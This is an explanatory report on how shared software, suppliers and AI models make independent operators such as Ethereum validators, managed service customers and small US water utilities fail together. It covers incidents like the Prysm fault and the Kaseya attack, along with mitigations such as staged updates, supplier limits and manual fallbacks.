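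At the worst point of the Prysm fault, only 75% of Ethereum validators were taking part, about eight percentage points above the level needed to make blocks final. Over 42 epochs, validators missed 248 of 1,344 turns to add a block (18.5%) and lost about 382 ETH in rewards, worth more than a million dollars. The other programs kept the ledger going, and Offchain Labs credits them with preventing any noticeable effect on users. The fault also had some effect beyond the validators running Prysm. *Post Fusaka issues summary*, notes by Ethereum developers, describes slow block delivery and many short branches of the ledger that the network soon abandoned.

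The Prysm team first heard of the problem about 45 minutes after it began, and an hour later told all operators to restart the program with a different setting. Participation rose above 80% within 11 minutes of the announcement, but took more than two and a half hours to pass 95% because each operator had to make the change for itself.

Other software had different faults after the same upgrade. *Fusaka Client Bugs* lists one in Nimbus. On December 9, a service that assembles blocks for many validators began to produce invalid ones because it relied on an outdated copy of another team's code. The network rejected those blocks, and engineers restored the service in about 55 minutes, according to Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025). The invalid blocks did not enter the ledger because each program on the network checks blocks for itself.

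### When two programs had the same weakness

In May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks on two consecutive days, first for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. Validator participation fell as low as 30.7%. Only about a third of the network used the Prysm client software, so Prysm alone couldn't explain why more than two-thirds of validators were missing. Teku, another client, had the same weakness.

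Votes that referred to old blocks caused the problems in 2023 too. They were valid, but checking them took so much computation that both programs ran out of capacity. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these votes were difficult inputs. Lighthouse kept working because its developers had designed it to ignore such votes under heavy load. Offchain Labs points out that this choice would have caused trouble if the ledger had split into competing versions, because the old votes might then have mattered. Since neither design was better in every situation, there is good reason to have both.

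The Ethereum network recovered from each failure without anyone intervening. The 2023 failures affected far more validators than the 2025 one but cost them less, mainly because they were shorter. Penalties and missed rewards from the 2023 failures came to an estimated 83 ETH or more.

If every program has less than a third of the deposits, Ethereum can keep making blocks final when any one of them stops. It could survive the loss of any two at once, as in 2023, only if each had less than about a sixth. The network is far from that. Lighthouse may have had more than 56% by December 12, 2025, which Offchain Labs attributes to the Prysm incident. After Prysm failed, some operators probably switched to Lighthouse, the most popular alternative. That was sensible for each of them, but it brought the network closer to the two-thirds share at which a fault in one program could make an invalid ledger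 final.

Ethereum's rules are meant to discourage operators from concentrating on the same client software by penalizing joint failures more heavily. A validator that goes offline alone misses some rewards, but one that goes offline along with more than a third of the network can also lose part of its deposit. The penalty for contradictory votes also grows with the number of validators that cast them at around the same time. The share of validators running Lighthouse, one of these clients, suggests that the penalties have not been enough to make operators spread evenly across clients.

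### What the successes have in common

These three networks are well known and survived, so we can't infer from them how often networks of independent operators succeed. They do help explain what such networks need.

Common rules let one operator's work replace another's. Any root server can stand in for another, and Ethereum can continue without Prysm because the other programs follow the same specification. Elections are different because no other county could have opened Westchester's polling places, but state rules about paper ballots made it possible to finish the job later. A mistake in the common rules or in shared data would still affect everyone.

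Technical differences between systems helped only when they affected the part that failed. Separate teams built the Ethereum clients Prysm and Teku, but both had trouble processing old votes in 2023. Lighthouse, a third client, handled those votes differently, which helped. Many of the water utilities attacked in July 2026 had separate owners but used the same controllers.

Specialists, some of them on call around the clock, maintain the root servers and Ethereum's programs. Many election offices don't even have a full-time administrator. They can manage with less technical skill partly because people who know nothing about software can read a paper ballot and agree on how it was marked.

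All three systems can also find a faulty part and work around or correct it, but at very different speeds. A provider's computer detects within seconds that a root server hasn't answered, and Ethereum's programs reject an invalid block almost at once. An election audit takes days or weeks, which is acceptable because winners don't take office immediately. A town that pays benefits or treats drinking water may have much less time to find a mistake before it causes harm.

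## How can independent operators share help without sharing failures?

The root servers and Ethereum have specialists on call, but a small town can rarely afford even one, so it usually shares one. It may pay a managed service provider, a company that looks after the computers of many customers, or join a program run by a state or trade association. Smart Cities Dive quotes the usual argument for sharing, that asking every local organization to hire analysts and buy its own security tools "doesn't scale". But a service that many operators use is a shared component, and anyone who breaks into a provider that can control its customers' computers can then control them too.

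In 2019, ransomware crippled 22 Texas cities and towns after hackers got into one company that served them all, according to ProPublica's *The new target that enables ransomware hackers to paralyze dozens of towns*. In the same month, a breach at a provider in Wisconsin cut 400 dental practices off from their files.

### From one program to 1,500 businesses

The Kaseya attack of July 2, 2021 started one step further up the chain, with VSA, a Kaseya program that service providers use to manage their customers' computers remotely. According to TechTarget, the attackers used previously unknown flaws to get past VSA's login, then installed ransomware with the program's ordinary management functions. They did not need to alter Kaseya's code, because VSA was designed to install software on other people's computers.

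*Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021) reports that about 50 of Kaseya's direct customers were breached, including about 35 service providers. The attack spread through these providers to up to 1,500 other businesses, or about 40 for each provider. Some victims had probably never heard of Kaseya. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of stores because a company that maintained its tills used Kaseya's VSA software.

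Kaseya estimated that its software indirectly served 800,000 to a million businesses, so even 1,500 victims would be less than 0.2% of them. Outside experts suspected that the company's victim count was too low, according to The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021). The share may have been small partly because the attackers entered separate servers. In a statement quoted by Rapid7 (2021), Kaseya said all the direct victims ran VSA on their own equipment. The company found no sign that anyone had entered the version it hosted, but shut that down too as a precaution, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*. Kaseya began restoring service on July 11, so customers the attackers never reached lost the tool for nine days.

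Similar attacks have continued. In 2025 criminals took over a service provider's copy of SimpleHelp, another remote management program, and used it to reach several organizations. Sophos reports in *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* that one customer had separate protection that stopped the ransomware from encrypting its files, though Sophos sells that protection. In August 2026 the security company Anomali warned of attacks on N-able N-central, a program common among firms that serve US state and local governments. An incomplete patch let attackers skip the login and then control every computer the program managed. Anomali gave no count of victims.

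A failure at a shared supplier can also stop its customers' services even if no one gains access to the customers' systems. Early in 2026, ransomware shut down BridgePay, a company that processes payments, and residents in several states could not pay their water bills. One local government in Kansas restored payments within days because another of its suppliers found a way around BridgePay, according to *Ransomware Attack at Payment Platform Provider BridgePay Causes Disruptions at Water Utilities* by WaterISAC, a nonprofit that warns water utilities about attacks.

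### Which kinds of help link failures?

Operators can judge the risk of outside help by whether the provider can change a town's systems before anyone in the town accepts the change. A computer will usually carry out a mistaken command, whereas a clerk who receives a mistaken warning can check or ignore it.

| What operators share | What could go wrong for all of them |
|---|---|
| Warnings | A false alarm, or an attack that nobody reports |
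| Training and standards | The same bad advice |
| Emergency staff | Too few people when many towns need them at once |
| Monitoring that can only read | Theft of a list of every town's weaknesses |
| Logins | Everyone locked out, or an intruder let in everywhere |
| Automatic updates | Every system stopped by one defect |
| Remote control | An attacker's commands carried out everywhere |
| A common AI model | The same wrong decision in every town |

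The risks in the first four rows are smaller, because an error there does not stop a pump by itself. Sharing emergency staff works well as long as failures stay independent. A team that can restore five towns a week would easily handle two failures a year. If 30 towns failed on the same weekend, as in Minnesota, the last would wait six weeks. A region that shares a team therefore also needs an agreement with teams elsewhere.

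Warnings become more dangerous when software acts on them automatically. Operators can safely email each other descriptions of attacks. CrowdStrike's faulty file contained only such descriptions, but customers' computers loaded it automatically. An AI agent allowed to block connections or shut down equipment whenever a warning arrives would create the same danger.

### Current help for US water utilities

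The largest new program is the Water Watch Center. The National Rural Water Association, a trade group, launched it in August 2026 with DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts. According to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*, Franklin had already recruited about 450 volunteers and paired many of them with utilities in seven states, and that work showed how hard it would be to reach the rest of the country the same way.

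The center therefore pays five security companies to watch the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. When a company's software detects a possible attack, the company alerts the utility, which can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. The service is free for the utilities, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that grants fund it, starting with one from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Volunteers connect each utility to the service, a step that Cybersecurity Dive reports is among the largest costs.

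By November the center was providing monitoring or other help in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is about 0.2% of the roughly 45,000 community systems small enough to qualify, and some of the systems that contacted the center may not have received help yet. The center has published no evidence that it has prevented an attack. Jake Braun, who helped found Franklin, told Cybersecurity Dive that the federal government will eventually have to pay if the program is to reach tens of thousands of utilities.

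The center's monitoring software is a shared component, but dividing the utilities among five companies limits the damage if it fails. If each company had a 2% yearly chance of a failure that stopped all its customers, and they failed independently, expected harm to 100 utilities under the square rule would be 43, compared with 200 for a single company. But Braun describes the five as a test to find the best way of delivering the service. If the center then moves every utility to the company that does best, it will lose this protection.

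Free help does little for a utility that has nobody to act on it. Braun described a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports on a two-year pilot of free training. The goal was to attract up to 200 utilities, but only 72 began the course and 43 finished. In a survey of 57 participants, the most common reasons for not acting on the training were a lack of security staff (26 answers) and a lack of money (24). Utilities that joined through a trade association were more likely to finish than those recruited in other ways. New York made the course more attractive by counting it toward renewal of wastewater operators' licences.

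A utility with so few staff has a strong reason to let the monitoring company make repairs remotely. That would solve the shortage of people but also give the company the kind of access that made the Kaseya attack possible. In-person help avoids this tradeoff but is slow. The US Department of Agriculture tested adding cybersecurity to the work of its "circuit riders", technicians who travel between rural utilities. In a year they completed 24 full assessments and contacted nearly 300 utilities, according to FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026). Utilities were most willing to take part when someone came in person and used plain language.

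Project Watershed 250, a six-month federal pilot in Texas, began on August 31. It gives utilities free services from government agencies and private companies, including the AI developer Reflection AI. The White House may extend it to other states and rural communities, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026).

Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky argue in CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) that such pilots don't address the underlying causes. They propose a federal plan with stronger defenses for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. Treating the two groups differently makes sense because about 5,000 large and medium-sized systems serve most of the population, while the other 45,000 or so each serve 3,300 people or fewer. A Senate bill they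 discuss, the Water Cyber Shield Act, would provide $600 million a year. Divided equally, that is about $12,000 per system, which is far too little for each to employ a specialist but enough for a dozen or so to share one.

The Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives state and local governments warnings and practical assistance, some of the safest help to share. The federal government stopped funding it in September 2025, and it turned to membership fees. The Cyber Readiness Institute expects such cuts to worsen the shortage of staff and money. Only 1% of community water systems belong to WaterISAC, which also charges fees, according to FDD. This suggests that fees will exclude many small operators. In July 2026, WaterISAC began offering a free year of membership to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people and belong to the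 rural association (WaterISAC, 2026).

### Releasing updates in stages

Operators can share automatic updates more safely if they receive each update on different days. Suppose a provider serves 100 towns, and 1% of its updates contain a defect that stops every system that installs them. The provider sends an update to five towns and waits a day, then sends it to 20 more and waits two days, then sends it to the other 75. Each pause has a 90% chance of revealing a defect not yet found.

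| When someone finds the defect | Chance | Towns down |
|---|---|---|
| During the first pause | 90% | 5 |
| During the second pause | 9% | 25 |
| After the last stage | 1% | 100 |

A defective update stops about eight towns on average instead of 100. Under the square rule, the expected harm per update falls from 100 to 1.8.

If the update closes a security flaw, staging the release leaves towns exposed for longer. In this example, 95 towns are exposed on the first day and 75 on each of the next two. If an attacker could enter every exposed town at once, the staged release would do more harm than good when the daily chance of such an attack exceeded about 0.5%. If the attacker had to enter each town separately, with independent results, the threshold would be about 4% per town per day.

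The PHP flaws of October 2026 show why one schedule doesn't suit every update. Large-scale attack attempts began soon after the patches came out, so a three-day wait could have been a mistake. Shortening both pauses to two hours would raise the limit for an attack on all exposed towns from 0.5% to about 8% a day, if two hours still revealed nine in ten defects. Two hours would have been enough to reveal the defect in CrowdStrike's file, but not the one behind Microsoft's email outage.

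The towns that install an update first also have to resemble the rest. If a defect affects only a type of server that ten of the 100 towns use, there is a 58% chance that five towns chosen at random include none of those ten. A provider can avoid this by choosing at least one town with each type of server. It may have to pay them, because every town would rather let its neighbors find the defects, and a voluntary update goes untested if all the towns wait.

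### Limiting a supplier's reach

A region can also limit how many operators depend on one supplier, as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. This raises costs, since each supplier needs its own staff and gives smaller discounts. The limit also has to cover the suppliers' own tools. Suppose 100 towns hire ten service providers, with ten towns each, and eight providers use the same remote management program while the other two share another. No provider has more than a 10% share, but an attack on the first program reaches 80 towns. If each program fails in 2% of years and takes down every town it manages, the expected harm is 137, compared with the earlier figure of about 24 for ten independent providers.

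Operators can use permissions to limit what a shared tool does without replacing it. A town can let monitoring software read a pump controller's data but not change its program, and special hardware can make the connection physically one-way. For repairs, a town can turn on remote access only for scheduled sessions. If each of 100 towns opened its connection for two hours a week, at different times, an intruder who controlled the provider's systems for one hour would find about two towns open. An intruder who stayed hidden for a week could still reach all of them. When a pump fails, the town also has to wait for its session or send someone to turn on the connection, possibly at night.

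AI decisions need a different safeguard, because a shared model can be wrong even when no one has broken in. For important cases, a town can ask a second model from another developer and have staff decide when the two disagree. Suppose each model wrongly decides 3% of 10,000 yes-or-no claims, and both are wrong on 1%. The models then disagree on 400 claims. If staff decide all of those correctly, the number of wrong decisions falls from 300 to 100. At ten minutes per claim, this takes staff about 67 hours, and the town must also pay for the second model. Only about nine wrong decisions would remain if the models' errors were independent, but models from different developers share too many errors for that. The second opinion is therefore most useful where a mistake is harmful and hard to reverse, such as when the town stops someone's benefits.

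### Keeping manual operation in practice

A manual fallback is the least likely to share a flaw with a computer. Geer argues that manual methods rarely have a common way of failing, while software usually does. Many manual methods already exist and are paid for, and keeping them would cost far less than rebuilding them after everyone has abandoned them, so he wants them in regular use.

Regular use matters because people forget how to do a job that a machine does for them. Geer's main example is aviation, where pilots' manual skills decline if the autopilot does most of the flying. He cites a 2013 *Aviation Week* editorial that called for crews to fly a minimum number of takeoffs and landings by hand every six months.

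A water utility could set a similar minimum. The EPA and CISA offer free exercises in which staff talk through an attack, and the trade publisher Cahaba Media Group recommends rehearsing the hardest case, with the controls locked during peak demand. Staff also have to turn the valves, because talking through a plan won't reveal that one has rusted shut. If two employees practice for four hours every three months, that takes 32 hours a year in total, the same as patching the controllers twice in the earlier small-town example. Maintaining the old gauges and hand controls costs extra.

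Offices need a fallback too. Attacks in recent years have forced dozens of US water utilities to go offline, run equipment by hand or suspend billing, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026). Geer gives cash as an example of an alternative worth preserving. A utility that still accepted cash or checks could have collected some of its bills while BridgePay was down. A town whose benefits system fails could repeat last month's payments from a list it keeps offline. Some residents would get the wrong amount until the town corrected it the next month, but they could still buy food.

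### The regulator's dilemma

Each town can protect itself by having a second supplier ready to take over, but if all the towns choose the same two suppliers, they will still fail together. Beale and colleagues studied this problem in banks in 2011. A bank that spreads its money over many investments is less likely to fail. But if every bank spreads its money over nearly the same investments, a loss large enough to ruin one will ruin the rest. A regulator who cares most about joint failures may prefer banks to spread their money differently, even if that leaves some of them individually less safe.

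The same can happen with technology. Imagine ten suppliers that fail independently. The best two each fail in 2% of years and the other eight in 3%. Each of 100 towns has a main supplier and a backup, and stops work only if both fail in the same year. If each town chooses for itself, they all pick the best two. The alternative is to divide the towns into five groups of 20, each with a different pair of suppliers.

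| | Every town uses the best two | Five groups with different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average town's yearly chance of stopping | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Yearly chance that all 100 stop | 0.04% | Practically zero |
| Expected harm under the square rule | 4 | 1.6 |

The varied arrangement reduces expected harm by 60%, but it more than doubles the risk for the 80 towns that give up the best suppliers. Those towns have no reason to agree unless someone compensates them. If harm is only proportional to the number of towns down, relying on the best two suppliers would also be better for the region, and the towns would be right to refuse.

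The calculation favors the uniform arrangement by assuming that the backup can serve all the towns at once. If the main supplier fails and 100 towns switch to the same backup within an hour, they may overload it, as redirected traffic overloaded Microsoft's remaining servers in November.

Beale and colleagues found that how much risk the banks carried and how much their holdings differed could largely explain the expected cost of joint failures in their model. A regulator could estimate both from the individual banks' holdings, but no bank can do this alone because it sees only its own. Likewise, a town knows which suppliers it uses but not which ones its neighbors use, and a supplier knows its customers but may not know who provides their backup.

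### Who can see a shared dependence?

In finance, the European Union has begun to collect this information. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to regulators. For important functions, the register also covers subcontractors, so it could reveal that two suppliers rely on the same cloud. The EU's financial supervisors combined the registers and in November 2025 named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They considered how many firms depend on each supplier, what they use it for, and how hard it would be to replace.

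The supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes, but the law does not limit how many firms may use the same one. The law also requires each firm to consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier before it signs an important contract. That rule protects the individual firm, but if all banks respond by adding the same second cloud provider, they could produce the uniformity that Beale and colleagues warned about.

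Dependence on common AI models is harder to see. The EU's first list included no company whose main business is developing AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell access to models as well as cloud services. A bank may also use a model that is built into another company's software. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested indicators for monitoring how far firms rely on the same AI suppliers. Most authorities were still at an early stage of collecting such data.

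The US water sector has no comparable register. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky explain that the EPA lacks clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water systems and withdrew a 2023 attempt after opposition and lawsuits. The agency's checklist for buying technology now includes criteria for integrators and managed service providers, according to GovCIO Media's *Growing Cyber Risks Push EPA to Modernize Water Sector Security*. The checklist can help a town judge whether a supplier is careful, but it doesn't show how many other towns have hired the same company.

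A register of which products each town uses would also help an attacker who stole it find every town with a vulnerable one. Regulators can reduce that danger by publishing only totals and keeping the names offline. Some precautions require neither a national register nor new powers. A state or charity that pays for a service can assign towns to different suppliers from the start and, before signing the contract, ask each supplier which remote management program, cloud and AI model it relies on.
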